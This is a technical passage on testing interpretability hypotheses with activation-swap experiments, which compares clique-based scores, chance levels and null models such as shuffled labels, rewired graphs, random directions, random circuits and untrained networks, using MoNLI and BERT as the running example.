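The variable *R* is the word relation, with 0 for narrower-to-broader and 1 for broader-to-narrower. The variable *N* is negation, with 1 if the sentences contain "not" and 0 otherwise. The correct answer is *R* ⊕ *N* (exclusive or), which is 0 ("entailment") if the two values are equal and 1 ("neutral") if they differ.

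Under the hypothesis, a swap from source *j* into base *i* replaces the relation and keeps the negation, so the output should be *R*ⱼ ⊕ *N*ᵢ. If the site is inert, the output remains the base's answer, *R*ᵢ ⊕ *N*ᵢ. These outputs are equal exactly when *R*ᵢ = *R*ⱼ, so the graph for an inert site joins inputs with the same word relation.

Swapping a site that carries the answer produces the source's answer, *R*ⱼ ⊕ *N*ⱼ. This matches the prediction only if *N*ᵢ = *N*ⱼ, so the graph joins inputs with the same negation status. Swapping a site that carries only the negation produces *R*ᵢ ⊕ *N*ⱼ, which matches the prediction only if the two inputs have the same correct answer.

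All three conditions are symmetric, so a swap succeeds in one direction if and only if it succeeds in the other. Each graph therefore splits into two cliques with no edges between them:

| What the site holds | Inputs joined if they share | Cliques | Impactful edges in the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing that later layers use | word relation | 1,339 and 1,339 | none |
| the final answer | negation status | 1,476 and 1,202 | 544,644 (50%) |
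| the negation | correct answer | 1,339 and 1,339 | 443,538 (50%) |

(No paper reports these figures. They follow from the dataset's published counts if the network answers every unswapped example correctly and the sites behave exactly as described.)

The filters from 2020 and 2021 reject the inert site, as they were meant to, but accept the other two. At the answer-carrying site, every input has at least 601 edges where the swap changes the output, and the 2020 search never required more than 10. That search would first delete the negated examples, which have fewer edges, and then return all 1,476 others. That set is 15 times the size of the clique that Geiger and colleagues found in BERT.

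Geiger and colleagues claimed in 2021 that one impactful edge guarantees that the network uses the variable. In a sense, this holds even here. Without negation, the answer is the same as the word relation, so a site that carries one also carries the other, and later layers use that information.

But the claim was about a variable that the network later combines with "not". At a site that carries the answer, the network has already combined them. The activations that stand for "entailment" there would have to represent narrower-to-broader in examples without "not" and broader-to-narrower in examples with it, and a single alignment can't assign both values to the same activations.

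### Requiring a clique to mix contexts

The remedy is to require a clique to also contain different values of the other variables in the hypothesis. For MoNLI, the clique must include examples with and without "not". No clique at a site that carries the answer can meet this requirement.

Checking each variable separately isn't enough. At the negation-carrying site, one clique contains the 738 narrower-to-broader examples without "not" and the 601 broader-to-narrower examples with it. The clique includes both relations and both kinds of sentence, but the site doesn't hold the relation.

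Relation and negation combine in four ways, and each of the three wrong sites divides these combinations into two pairs. A clique with at least three of the four combinations therefore rules out all three sites. The made-up clique of *taxi*, *sitars*, *plants* and *flowers* passes this test because it lacks only the broader-to-narrower combination without "not".

The published results for BERT don't show whether the site holds the relation or the answer. The 2020 paper shows the substituted words in the clique of 98, but its text doesn't give the number of negated examples. If all 98 had the same negation status, we could not use the clique to tell which of the two the site holds. Counting the negated examples would take a few minutes with the original data.

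A site that carries the final answer is a realistic possibility here. Geiger and colleagues also trained probes to read the final answer from the activations, and the probes did well at 32 of the 36 sites, including the one they chose for the full set of swaps. This doesn't show that later layers use the answer at that site.

The site can't have been a perfect example of either kind, because the search would then have returned either 1,476 inputs or none. But random failures could hide the pattern. If 3.7% of swaps at an answer-carrying site failed independently, about 7% of the edges within each group would disappear, and the largest clique would shrink from 1,476 inputs to about 98, according to the expected-clique formula applied within the larger group. The narrow vocabulary of BERT's clique is evidence against this explanation, because random failures would leave a broad mix of words.

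A network might store the relation at one site when there is no "not" and at another when there is, a possibility the 2020 paper raised. The hypothesis would then be true for the examples without "not", but no clique could meet the requirement to mix contexts. Failing to meet the requirement therefore leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

Swaps between negated and non-negated sentences can help to show whether a site carries the answer or is just ignored in negated sentences. Suppose the base is the negated sentence *plants* and the source is the non-negated sentence *car*, which has the same word relation but a different answer. The swap would change the output from "entailment" to "neutral" if the site carries the answer, but would leave it at "entailment" if the network ignores the site in negated sentences.

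The way a graph splits into groups also helps diagnose the failure. If the groups differ in the hypothesised variable, the site may be inert. If they differ in another variable, the site probably carries something that already depends on that variable. In Li and colleagues' logic task, for example, the groups differed in "*a* and *b*", the variable missing from the hypothesis.

Li and colleagues' factual-recall graph splits by language and looks more like the inert pattern. When they allowed fewer groups, the search first separated English-speaking cities from the rest, then Spanish-speaking cities. An inert site would give the same order if English and Spanish were the two most common languages in the sample.

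### Five cases on one design

To compare the summaries fairly, we apply them to the same design. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs. The hypothesised variable *X* and a context variable *C* each take two values, with 250 inputs for every combination, and the correct answer is *X* ⊕ *C*. This is MoNLI with rounder numbers. The network answers all unswapped inputs correctly, and the hypothesis is that the site carries *X*.

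Consider five ways the site might behave:

- **Random output:** every swap produces an independent coin flip.
- **Inert:** no swap changes the answer.
- **Answer-carrying:** every swap copies the source's answer.
- **True with failures:** the site carries *X*, but 2% of swaps fail independently.
- **True for 400 inputs:** swaps among 400 inputs always succeed, and all other swaps are coin flips. The 400 inputs have the same balance of *X* and *C* as the rest.

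| Case | Success, all swaps | Success, impactful swaps | Largest clique | Largest near-clique, 95% | Largest near-clique, 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random output | 0.50 | 0.50 | 8 or 9 | 9 or 10 | 8 or 9 |
| inert | 0.50 | 0 | 500 (no impactful edges) | 513 | 505 |
| answer-carrying | 0.50 | 0.50 | 500 | 513 | 505 |
| true with failures | 0.98 | 0.98 | about 142 | 1,000 | below about 475 |
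| true for 400 inputs | 0.58 | 0.58 | 400 | about 415 | about 405 |

(All of these values are calculated from the assumptions above, and none comes from a published experiment.)

For random output, the edge density is 0.25, and the expected number of cliques is 335 for size 8 and 0.56 for size 9. Balister and colleagues give a formula for the size of the largest near-clique in such a graph. At a 95% threshold, the formula gives about 10, which agrees with a direct count. Their simulations suggest that the formula is fairly accurate even for graphs of 50 or 100 points.

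The near-cliques of 513 consist of one whole group of 500 and 13 inputs from the other group. Every swap between the 13 and the 500 fails, but those 6,500 missing edges are just under 5% of the pairs in the near-clique. At an inert site, this near-clique contains both values of *X*, although every impactful swap in it fails. At an answer-carrying site, it can contain all four combinations of *X* and *C*. The mixed-context requirement for near-cliques must therefore include successful swaps between contexts as well as the presence of different contexts.

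### Why clique size can rank a wrong site above a right one

The answer-carrying site scores much higher on clique size (500) than the site that really carries *X* (142), even though 98% of swaps at the *X* site succeed. Both cliques contain many impactful edges, so the 2021 filter doesn't fix this.

This comparison is somewhat unfair, because swaps at the wrong site never misfire and swaps at the right one do. If 2% of swaps at the wrong site, which carries the answer, also misfire, its largest clique drops from 500 to about 115. The right site's largest clique is then bigger, but only 142, although its success rate is about twice as high. The wrong site would match it if its misfire rate fell to 1.5%. Clique size is therefore more sensitive to a small difference in reliability than to whether the hypothesis holds for half of the pairs or all of them.

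The search method can widen the gap. *Cliques, Quasi-Cliques, and Bicliques in Random Graphs* (Le, Pavan and colleagues, 2026) reports that all known fast algorithms find cliques of only about half the maximum size in large random graphs. In the case with 2% failures, a search that goes through the inputs once and keeps each one that fits would typically end with about 92 inputs. At a perfect answer-carrying site, the same search always finds all 500 inputs of one group.

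Near-cliques can correct the ranking, but only if the threshold is low enough. If a share *f* of swaps fail at random, the edge density of a true hypothesis is (1 − *f*)², which is 96% when 2% of swaps fail. All 1,000 inputs then form a single near-clique at a 95% threshold, while the answer-carrying site's largest near-clique is about half that size. At the 98% threshold that Li and colleagues used, the order reverses again, and the right site's largest near-clique is smaller than those of the two perfect wrong sites. A fully correct hypothesis passes a 98% threshold as a whole only if no more than about 1% of its swaps fail.

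However, clique size is much better than the average at finding a subset of inputs where the hypothesis holds. In the fifth case, 40% of the inputs fit perfectly, but pairs within this subset make up only 16% of all pairs. Half of those pairs would have succeeded by chance, so the subset raises the success rate by just 8 percentage points. If the hypothesis held for 10% of the inputs, the increase would be half a percentage point.

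The clique of 400 makes the subset obvious, since the largest clique in a random graph with the same 37% density would have about 11 members. Bogerd (2020) proved in *Quasi-cliques in inhomogeneous random graphs* that when edges have unequal probabilities, the size of the largest near-clique depends mainly on the highest edge probability. Searching for the largest near-clique will therefore find the best region of a graph, but its size is a poor guide to the rest.

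### Calculating the chance level

An inert site can have a success rate of 0.58, which is above the 0.50 that coin flips would give. If 70% of the inputs have one value of *X* and 30% have the other, two inputs share a value with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The average can't distinguish this site from one where the hypothesis is true for 400 inputs. Clique size without a filter is worse, because it is 700 for the inert site and only 400 for the other.

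The chance level therefore depends on the task and on which pairs the researcher tests. For an inert site, it is the share of swaps for which the hypothesis predicts no change. Asiaee recommends defining every score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and swaps. The researcher has to calculate the chance level for that same distribution.

Restricting the average to impactful swaps lowers the inert site's score to zero but doesn't correct the answer-carrying site's score, which depends on how often two inputs share a context. In MoNLI the contexts are nearly balanced, so 50.5% of all swaps at the answer-carrying site would succeed. If only 10% of the examples contained "not", with both relations equally common in each context, 82% of all swaps at that site would succeed, and so would 82% of the impactful ones.

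In Li and colleagues' logic task, the score expected from a wrong site depends heavily on what that site carries. They described the success rate of 0.78 for their crude first hypothesis as clearly above chance. An inert site would score 0.53, because the answer to "(*a* and *b*) or *c*" is "true" for 62.5% of inputs and two random inputs agree with probability 0.625² + 0.375². But an ideal site that carries only *c* would, as we saw, score 0.81. The measured rate was much too high for an inert site but slightly below the score for this other wrong site.

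The researcher can calculate these levels without running the network again. For each wrong site, the researcher lists the output that a swap there would produce for every tested pair and counts how often it matches the hypothesis's prediction. The researcher can also score the network's recorded outputs against each wrong site's rule. At a perfect answer-carrying site in MoNLI, the rule "copy the source's answer" would predict every output correctly, while the hypothesis about the word relation would predict about half of them correctly.

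### Splitting the success rate by type of pair

An average hides the differences between wrong sites because it mixes pairs on which they behave differently. In the design with *X* and *C*, there are four types of pair, each about a quarter of the total:

| The two inputs differ in | Prediction | Inert | Answer-carrying | Context-carrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither variable | hold | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
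| *C* only | hold | succeeds | fails | fails |
| *X* only | flip | fails | succeeds | fails |
| both | flip | fails | fails | succeeds |

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes a match between the network's output and the predicted output as evidence for the hypothesis. A match in the first row is not evidence for it when the alternatives are these three sites, because all three succeed there too.

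A researcher can report the four success rates separately and judge the hypothesis by the lowest. In the five cases above, the lowest rate is 0.50 for random output, 0 for both the inert and answer-carrying sites, 0.98 for the true hypothesis with failures, and 0.58 for the hypothesis that is true for 400 inputs. This ranks both wrong sites last, which neither the overall average nor clique size does. The lowest rate can't show which 400 inputs the hypothesis is true for, so the graph is still useful for finding them.

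A full table is impractical for the many tasks that have more than two answers and many possible contexts. It is simpler to look only at swaps where the predicted answer differs from both the base's answer and the source's. An inert site and an answer-carrying site both fail all of these. In the addition example from the first section, the base gives 9, the source gives 15 and the prediction is 14, so a single swap that outputs 14 is enough to exclude both.

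Muratore and Mathis describe a multiple-choice task with the same property. The base question labels its four options X, C, P and A, and the second is correct. The source question uses K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct. If the site carries the position of the correct option, the swap should make the network answer "A", the fourth label in the base. If the site is inert, the answer would stay "C", and if it carries the final label, the answer would be "D". Using different labels in the two questions separates the position from the answer. In MoNLI, a similar separation is possible only by pairing negated examples with non-negated ones.

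When there are two possible answers, the simpler rule selects only pairs that differ in both variables, such as *taxi* and *plants*. A site that carries context succeeds on all of these pairs, so the researcher also needs pairs that differ in only one variable.

Splitting the results this way can't expose a wrong site that gives the predicted output on every type of pair. The site in BERT that held the identities of the two words is an example. Later layers could work out the relation from the words, so no summary of the outputs at that site could have shown that the relation was missing.

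## Reference distributions made by shuffling labels, rewiring graphs and randomising networks

A researcher can calculate the score of an inert or answer-carrying site because its outputs follow a simple rule, but a site can also be wrong in ways nobody has thought to calculate. Another approach is to randomise one part of the experiment many times, score each random version the same way as the real one, and count how often a random version scores at least as well. This comparison can rule out different explanations depending on what the researcher randomises and what stays fixed.

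### The p-value from 999 random versions

If *b* of the *B* random versions score at least as high as the real result, the p-value estimate from the first section is

p = (1 + *b*) / (1 + *B*)

With *B* = 999, p is 13/1,000, or 1.3%, if *b* is 12, and 0.1%, the lowest possible value, if *b* is 0. The result is significant at the 5% level if *b* is 49 or less.

The formula works because, if the null model is true, the real result is one more random version. The 1,000 scores are then equally likely to fall in any order, so the real one has a 5% chance of being in the top 50. Ties count against the hypothesis, so if all 999 random versions tie with the real result, p is 100%.

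*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the test is valid for any number of random versions, *B*, and that a small *B* only limits how low the p-value can go. With 20 random versions the minimum is 1/21, or 4.8%, so a result can be significant at the 5% level only if it is more extreme than all 20.

### Shuffling the hypothesis's labels

A table of swaps contains the network's outputs, and the hypothesis supplies only the predictions. A researcher can therefore do a permutation test by replacing the hypothesis with a random one and scoring the same outputs again, without rerunning the network.

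Shuffling the word relations among the MoNLI inputs puts the shuffled hypotheses at a disadvantage, because with the wrong relations the three-step algorithm would give wrong answers for about half of the inputs even without a swap. In the earlier design with 1,000 inputs, an inert site has a largest clique of 500, but the shuffled versions would reach only about 250. The inert site would therefore pass with a p-value of 0.1%, and so would an answer-carrying site.

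A safer version keeps the correct answers intact:

1. Give each input a card that lists its word relation and whether it contains "not".
2. Separate the inputs by correct answer, and shuffle the cards within each of the two sets.
3. Predict every swap from the new cards, compare the predictions with the stored outputs, and calculate the same statistic as before, using the same search if the statistic is clique size.
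4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 999 shuffled versions.

Every input now has a card that gives its correct answer, though often for the wrong reason. For example, *taxi* may get the *plants* card, which lists "broader-to-narrower" and "negated". These labels also combine to "entailment".

The five-input table is small enough to try every arrangement. There are six, and each one makes a different pair of inputs broader-to-narrower:

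| Inputs labelled broader-to-narrower | Swaps that match the prediction |
|---|---|
| plants, car (the real labels) | 80% |
| taxi, flowers | 60% |
| plants, flowers | 50% |
| taxi, sitars | 50% |
| plants, sitars | 40% |
| taxi, car | 30% |

The real labels fit best, but with six arrangements the p-value can't be lower than 1/6, or 17%.

The shuffle correctly gives the inert site a p-value of 100%. After a swap, the output there is the base's correct answer, so whether it matches the prediction depends only on the two inputs' cards. Moving the cards to other inputs therefore gives a graph of the same shape, and all 999 shuffled versions tie with the real one. The same argument applies to a site that carries the final answer. This holds however many inputs have each card, so the researcher doesn't need to work out a chance level first.

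A pass rules out the possibility that the real labels fit no better than randomly chosen ones that give the same answers. It doesn't show that the site carries exactly this variable, because a related one may also fit better than chance. Take Li and colleagues' rule "(*a* and *b*) or *c*", with each letter true half the time, and suppose that a site carries only *a*. The hypothesis that it carries "*a* and *b*" would match 87.5% of swaps, against about 75% with shuffled cards. With 1,000 inputs, this false hypothesis would pass easily. (These figures, like the others for this test, are calculated from the stated assumptions and do not come from a published experiment.)

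The test is also useless if the hypothesised variable is the answer itself, as in Li and colleagues' first hypothesis. All inputs with the same answer then have the same value of the variable, so shuffling cannot change what the swap inserts.

If the researcher trained an alignment to make the hypothesis succeed, each shuffled set of labels needs its own trained alignment and its own swaps. Rescoring the existing swaps isn't enough, because the training favoured the real labels.

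### Keeping similar inputs together

Shuffling assumes that all inputs with the same answer are interchangeable if the null model is true. Near-duplicates break this assumption, and MoNLI probably has many, since BERT's clique of 98 involved only 13 of the 69 hyponyms.

Suppose the 1,000 inputs consist of 50 families of 20, where each family shares a word and contains equal numbers of all four combinations of relation and negation. Swaps work as predicted within a family but give random answers between families. The largest clique has 20 members. If we shuffle the labels across individual inputs, most families split into halves with conflicting predictions, and the largest clique usually has 15 or 16 members. The hypothesis then passes with a p-value of 0.1%, even though any representation of the variable at the site works only for inputs that share a word.

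The remedy is to change the labels of a whole family together. For each family, toss a coin. On heads, reverse both the relation and the negation on every card in the family, which leaves the correct answers as they were. Predictions within a family then stay the same, every version has a clique of 20, and the p-value is 100%. A true hypothesis still passes, because its predictions also succeed between families, and the coin tosses disrupt those. (Reversing cards in unbalanced families would change how many inputs have each label. In that case, it is safer to exchange cards between families with the same make-up.)

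The number of families limits how small the p-value can be. Reversing every family gives the same predictions as reversing none, so five families allow only 2⁴ = 16 different sets of predictions, and the p-value can't be below 6%. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses a related test that exchanges labels only within matched pairs, and records the result as not testable if there are fewer than eight separate pairs.

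### Rewiring the graph

The graph itself can also be randomised. The independent-edge null keeps only the total number of edges, so a few very reliable inputs can be enough to reject it. A stricter null model also keeps each input's own number of edges, which graph theorists call its degree:

1. Pick two edges at random, say A–B and C–D.
2. Replace them with A–D and C–B, unless one of these edges already exists or the two original edges share an input.
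3. Repeat many times, for example ten times for every edge in the graph.
4. Search the rewired graph for its largest clique.

Tiwari and Basu (2026), in *Quasi-randomization tests for network interference*, used graphs of this kind to test whether a treatment given to one person affects that person's neighbours. They kept the treatments fixed and randomised the network. Their p-values are exact if the real network came from a process that depends only on the degrees. They note that this assumption gives the test more power but makes the p-values misleading if it is wrong.

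Passing the test shows that the clique is larger than the degrees alone would produce. This helps rule out unequal reliability, but a graph can pass even when its only structure is that some inputs are more reliable than others. In the invented MoNLI example where half of the inputs were reliable, the largest clique had 98 members. Rewired graphs would reach about 57, and an independent-edge graph of the same density would reach only 19. The example would still pass against the rewired graphs because rewiring keeps the degrees but reduces the density among the reliable inputs from 93% to about 86%.

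Rewiring does nothing about inert sites. In the 1,000-input design, every input at such a site has 499 edges, so the rewired graphs look like ordinary random graphs with half their edges present. Their largest cliques have about 15 members, against 500 in the real graph. (The clique sizes in this section are estimates from the expected-clique formula.)

Rewiring can't test the five-input graph because it preserves the number of edges at each input. *Plants* has an edge to every other input, *car* has one edge, and the others have three each. No other graph on these inputs has these degrees, so rewiring always returns the same graph and the p-value is 100%.

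### Random graphs with built-in groups

If the graph might split into groups for an uninteresting reason, the null model can include those groups. In a stochastic block model, each input belongs to a group, and the probability of an edge depends only on the groups of the two inputs. For MoNLI, the researcher could use the four combinations of relation and negation as groups, measure the edge density within and between them, and generate random graphs with the same densities.

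At a perfect inert or answer-carrying site, every density is either 0% or 100%, so every random graph is identical to the real one and the hypothesis fails the test, as it should. The model can also include random failures. For the earlier answer-carrying site where 3.7% of swaps misfire, a block model with groups for negated and non-negated sentences would produce cliques of about 98 inputs, the size found in BERT. If BERT's real clique turned out to be much larger than this null model allowed, misfires at an answer-carrying site would no longer explain it. The stored 2020 results would be enough for this test.

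A true hypothesis can fail this test, as it can with independent edges at a matched density, because swaps that misfire at random leave about the same density within and between all groups. The test can detect only structure that these densities don't capture, such as a subset of inputs where the hypothesis holds.

The researcher must also choose the groups in advance. Suppose the hypothesis holds for 400 of 1,000 inputs. With groups defined by relation and negation, the block model gives cliques of about 11, so the 400 inputs stand out. If an algorithm instead finds the groups from the graph, it may well put the 400 inputs in a group of their own, and the block model then produces a clique of 400 every time.

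### Random directions at the same site

All the null models described so far reuse the stored outputs, so they can't show what would have happened if the researcher had inserted something else at the site. Testing that requires new swaps.

When a method swaps only a few directions within a layer, one control is to swap the same number of randomly chosen directions, but this takes a lot of computing. With 1,000 inputs, a full table of pairwise swaps for each of 999 random choices would take almost a billion swaps. Using 19 random choices would reduce this to about 19 million, but the lowest possible p-value would then be 5%.

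It is also an easy control to beat. Two random directions in BERT's 768 dimensions contain on average only 0.26% of a vector's squared length, so swapping them will usually change nothing. Beating it shows little more than that the chosen directions affect the output. Directions that carry the final answer would beat it as easily as directions that carry the word relation.

One improvement is to draw the random directions to match the spread of the real activations, which favours the directions in which activations vary most. Another option, described in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), is to compare an intervention with a random disturbance of the same size at the same place. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) replaces the inserted activations with random vectors, then ranks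 the network's components and combines the best ones as in the real analysis.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, compared two kinds of random direction in the same experiment. Language models answered multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models then explained their answers, usually without mentioning the expert. The experiment tested whether the computation behind the explanation still used the identity of the cued option.

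Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that recovered which option the cue had named, with an R² between 0.94 and 0.97 on held-out questions. Eftekharizadeh then erased the activation along such a direction and measured how the probabilities for the explanation's first word changed, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the cue itself.

The two controls were:

- **a covariance-matched direction**, drawn at random to follow the spread of the activations at the site;
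- **a shuffled-identity direction**, fitted by the same procedure after scrambling the option labels separately for each training question.

In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the real direction had a small effect of 0.0028, which was clearly larger than the effect of erasing the covariance-matched direction in all three random repetitions. But the shuffled-identity direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, and the rule Eftekharizadeh had set in advance required the upper end of the confidence interval to be below 50%. Most of the effect therefore came from the fitting procedure and not from the identity of the cued option. With only the covariance-matched control, the effect would have looked specific to the cue.

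The shuffled control wasn't perfectly matched either. The fit depends on which pairs of options the training questions compare, and these pairs are the edges of a graph whose nodes are the options. Scrambling the labels separately for each question made this graph much denser. In one set of 340 questions, the median number of distinct pairs was 181 after scrambling, compared with 46 to 50 before. Eftekharizadeh reports this and calls the comparison a stress test that does not isolate the cue's identity. Applying a single scramble to all questions would have kept the density but only renamed the options, so the fitted direction would have been the real direction for some other pair.

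The size of the disturbance also matters. In a later test on Llama-3.2-1B, the real direction had a larger effect than both controls when the activation along it was replaced instead of erased. But Eftekharizadeh found that replacement along the real direction moved the activations about three times as far as replacement along the shuffled direction, and about twelve times as far as replacement along the covariance-matched one. The larger disturbance, and not the cue, may have caused the larger effect. Anyone who compares a swap with a random one should therefore report the size of both changes.

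### Random circuits of the same size

A circuit hypothesis claims that certain connections perform a task, so the natural test is to compare them with other sets of connections. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed an early formal version of this test in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* and applied it to four circuits that researchers had found in trained language models: copying a repeated sequence, working out who receives an object, choosing a later year, and completing the documentation of a Python function.

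They built each random circuit from random paths between the network's input and output, adding paths until the circuit had the required number of connections. They drew 100 such circuits and asked whether the real one matched the full model's behaviour better than at least 90% of random circuits would. To pass at the 5% level, a circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100. (This follows from the binomial distribution.)

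The recipient and later-year circuits passed even when the random circuits had 90% of the full model's connections, and the other two passed when the random circuits had 30%. None of the four passed a stricter test of whether the circuit performed as well as the full model. Removing about half of the connections in the later-year circuit, or 20% of those in the recipient circuit, also caused little loss. A circuit can therefore be far better than a random one and still describe the mechanism poorly.

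The result can also depend on where the random circuits come from. In another test, Shi and colleagues checked whether removing a circuit did more damage than removing a random one of the same size. All four circuits passed when the random ones came from the rest of the model, but the documentation circuit failed when they came from the whole model. The second version is harder to pass because a random circuit can include parts of the real one.

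In more recent work, Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size. Every circuit beat all 100, so passing the test didn't help to tell the better circuits from the worse ones.

Random circuits must be matched in size to the real circuits they are compared with. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured how often two reasonable ways of analysing a model led to different claims about it. With size held fixed, the claims differed for 27% of pairs for real circuits and 42% for random ones, so the real circuits were more stable. Pooling circuits of all sizes reversed the result, to 73% for real circuits and 68% for random ones, because random circuits with more than 1,000 connections touched all 156 components of the model and so always gave the same claim.

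For a swap experiment, the equivalent control is to swap a random set of units of the same size as the site. Like random directions, this control tests whether the chosen units have a different effect from random ones, but not whether they carry the hypothesised variable.

### Untrained networks

The most drastic option is to randomise the network's weights, keep its architecture and repeat the whole analysis. An untrained network hasn't learned the task, so if the method also finds the hypothesised variable there, the method is unreliable.

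*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found responses to social emotions in a dead fish. The paper looks for the same problem in language models. It trains linear probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using BERT's activations, then does the same with 20 randomly initialised copies of BERT. The probes on the trained BERT did much better than guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better than the probes on the random networks at any layer.

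The test didn't reject every result. In identifying parts of speech, the middle layers of the trained network did better than the random ones. An experiment on the locations of places kept the trained word embeddings of the language model Pythia-160m and randomised only the later parts. The embeddings already contained some information about location, but the final trained layers contained clearly more than the randomised ones. Randomising part of a network can show where the information comes from.

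These experiments used probes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* tested swaps, using trained alignments that could translate activations into variables in very flexible, non-linear ways. Swaps matched the predictions 100% of the time in randomly initialised language models on the task of working out who receives an object, and over 80% of the time in small untrained networks on a task about equality relations. With such a flexible method, a high success rate on a trained network is no evidence that the network learned the algorithm.

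The whole-vector swaps of 2020 and 2021 have the reverse problem. An untrained network may give the same answer to almost every input. After the researcher drops the inputs the network gets wrong, nearly all the rest could have the same correct answer, so hardly any swaps would test both answers. A trained network would beat this control simply because it can do the task. A fairer comparison might be a network that has learned the task but is known, from how it was built or trained, to use a different algorithm.

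### Choosing what to keep fixed

A null model that keeps too little of the real experiment is easy to reject even when the researcher's hypothesis is false, while one that keeps too much reproduces the effect the researcher is looking for. The table below shows both problems in four of the earlier cases with 1,000 inputs. It gives the size of the largest clique in the real experiment and the typical size under each null model that needs no new network runs. The built-in groups are the four combinations of variable and context.

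| Case | Real clique | Independent edges | Rewired edges | Built-in groups | Shuffled cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| inert site | 500 | 15 | 15 | 500 | 500 |
| answer-carrying site | 500 | 15 | 15 | 500 | 500 |
| true, but 2% of swaps fail | 142 | 142 | 142 | 142 | 115 |
| true for 400 inputs | 400 | 11 | 26 | 11 | 210 |

Independent and rewired edges give the wrong result in three of the four cases. They pass both wrong sites and fail the hypothesis that is true for all inputs. Built-in groups reject the wrong sites but also reject the true hypothesis with failures. Only the shuffled cards give the right result in every case, because no other null model in the table tests whether the labels matter.

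Shuffling the cards gives each site its own reference distribution, so a clique of 142 where shuffled cards give 115 is a better result than a clique of 500 where shuffled cards also give 500. The success rate works at least as well and doesn't require searching for a clique. For the true hypothesis, it is 98% with the real cards and about 50% with shuffled ones.

The first test should usually be to shuffle the labels while keeping similar inputs together. If the researcher swapped selected directions, the next step is to fit a control to shuffled labels and report the size of the changes. Untrained networks are most useful when the alignment is flexible.

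A researcher who requires a hypothesis to pass all of several tests, each at the 5% level, doesn't need to make any of them stricter. If one of the null models is true, the test against that model is enough to keep the false-positive rate at or below 5%. But if the researcher runs several tests and reports only the one that the hypothesis passed, the rate can exceed 5%.

| Null model | Randomised | Held fixed | New network runs | What a pass rules out |
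|---|---|---|---|---|
| shuffled cards | which input has which labels | stored outputs, correct answers, number of each card | none, unless the alignment was trained | the real labels fit no better than random labels that give the same answers |
| shuffled families | labels of whole families | the above, and predictions within each family | none, unless the alignment was trained | success comes only from near-duplicates |
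| rewired edges | which inputs are joined | each input's number of edges | none | the numbers of edges alone explain the clique |
| built-in groups | edges within and between groups | the groups and their edge densities | none | the chosen groups explain the clique |
| random directions | the directions swapped | the site, the number of directions and, ideally, the size of the change | a full set for each version | any similar disturbance would do the same |
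| shuffled-identity directions | the labels used to fit the directions | the site and the fitting procedure | a new fit and a full set for each version | the fitting procedure alone explains the effect |
| random circuits | the connections in the circuit | the number of connections | one evaluation for each circuit | any circuit of that size would do as well |
| untrained networks | the weights | the architecture and the method of analysis | the whole analysis for each network | the method finds the same result without any training |

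## Searching over sites, alignments and hypotheses before testing

The null models so far cover a test of one hypothesis at one site. Researchers usually try many sites and report the best result. Even if every candidate is false, the best score will be better than a typical one, so the test has to account for the search.

### Counting the choices

In 2020 Geiger and colleagues considered 36 sites in BERT. Testing every swap at every site would have taken almost 300 million runs, so they tested a random sample of swaps at each site and chose the site whose partial graph "exhibited the most clustering". They then tried ten thresholds in the greedy clique search, making 360 possible combinations of site and threshold, and kept the best result.

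The 2021 study by Geiger and colleagues searched more widely. It tested 14 variables at 11 layers (154 sets of experiments), with several token positions in each set. For the relation between the object noun phrases, the positions were four words and two kinds of marker, so the largest clique came from a search over about 66 sites. For a variable about a single pair of words, there were about 44 sites. The main results show only the best site for each variable, but an appendix maps the results for the others.

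If the variable is at none of the 36 sites and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%, assuming the tests are independent. With 154 independent tests, it is 99.96%. Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, which lowers these figures. If all 36 tests always agreed, the chance would be 5%.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. It works however the tests are related. With 36 sites, a result needs a p-value of at most 0.14%, which is possible with 999 random versions. With 154 tests, the limit is 0.032%, which requires at least 3,079 random versions.

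### Why the number of tries hardly matters for the 2020 result

In a random graph with half of its edges present, the expected number of cliques of any given size above 20 is less than 10⁻⁸. Multiplying this bound by 360, to correct for 36 sites and ten thresholds, gives only 3.6 × 10⁻⁶. This overcorrects, because the bound counts every clique in a graph and so already allows for the ten thresholds. Correcting only for the 36 sites gives 3.6 × 10⁻⁷.

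The choice of null model matters far more, because some of the 36 candidates could beat random edges for trivial reasons. A BERT classifier normally reads its answer from the last layer's vector above the start marker. In 2021 Geiger and colleagues left out the last layer because its other vectors can't affect the output. If the 2020 classifier worked the same way, two of its 36 sites had no effect on the output (layer 12 above each substituted word) and one completely determined it (layer 12 above the start marker).

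If BERT was right on about 94% of the examples without "not", that answer-carrying site would have had a clique of about 1,390 inputs, with plenty of impactful edges. A researcher who ran every swap at all 36 sites and reported the largest clique would have chosen it over the site with a clique of 98. (This follows from the architecture and the published counts, and Geiger and colleagues did not report it.)

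They chose layer 3 instead, using a measure of clustering that the paper doesn't define. In general, though, searching for clustered graphs favours inert and answer-carrying sites, because their graphs split into two complete groups. A wider search is more likely to include such a site, and Bonferroni's correction doesn't exclude it.

### Comparing the best score with the best score under the null

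A fairer comparison repeats the search on every random version. With shuffled labels, for example, the researcher would:

1. run the swaps at all 36 sites, using the same inputs;
2. shuffle the labels once, and score all 36 sites with the same shuffled labels;
3. keep only the highest of the 36 scores;
4. repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 999 such scores, and compare the real highest score with them.

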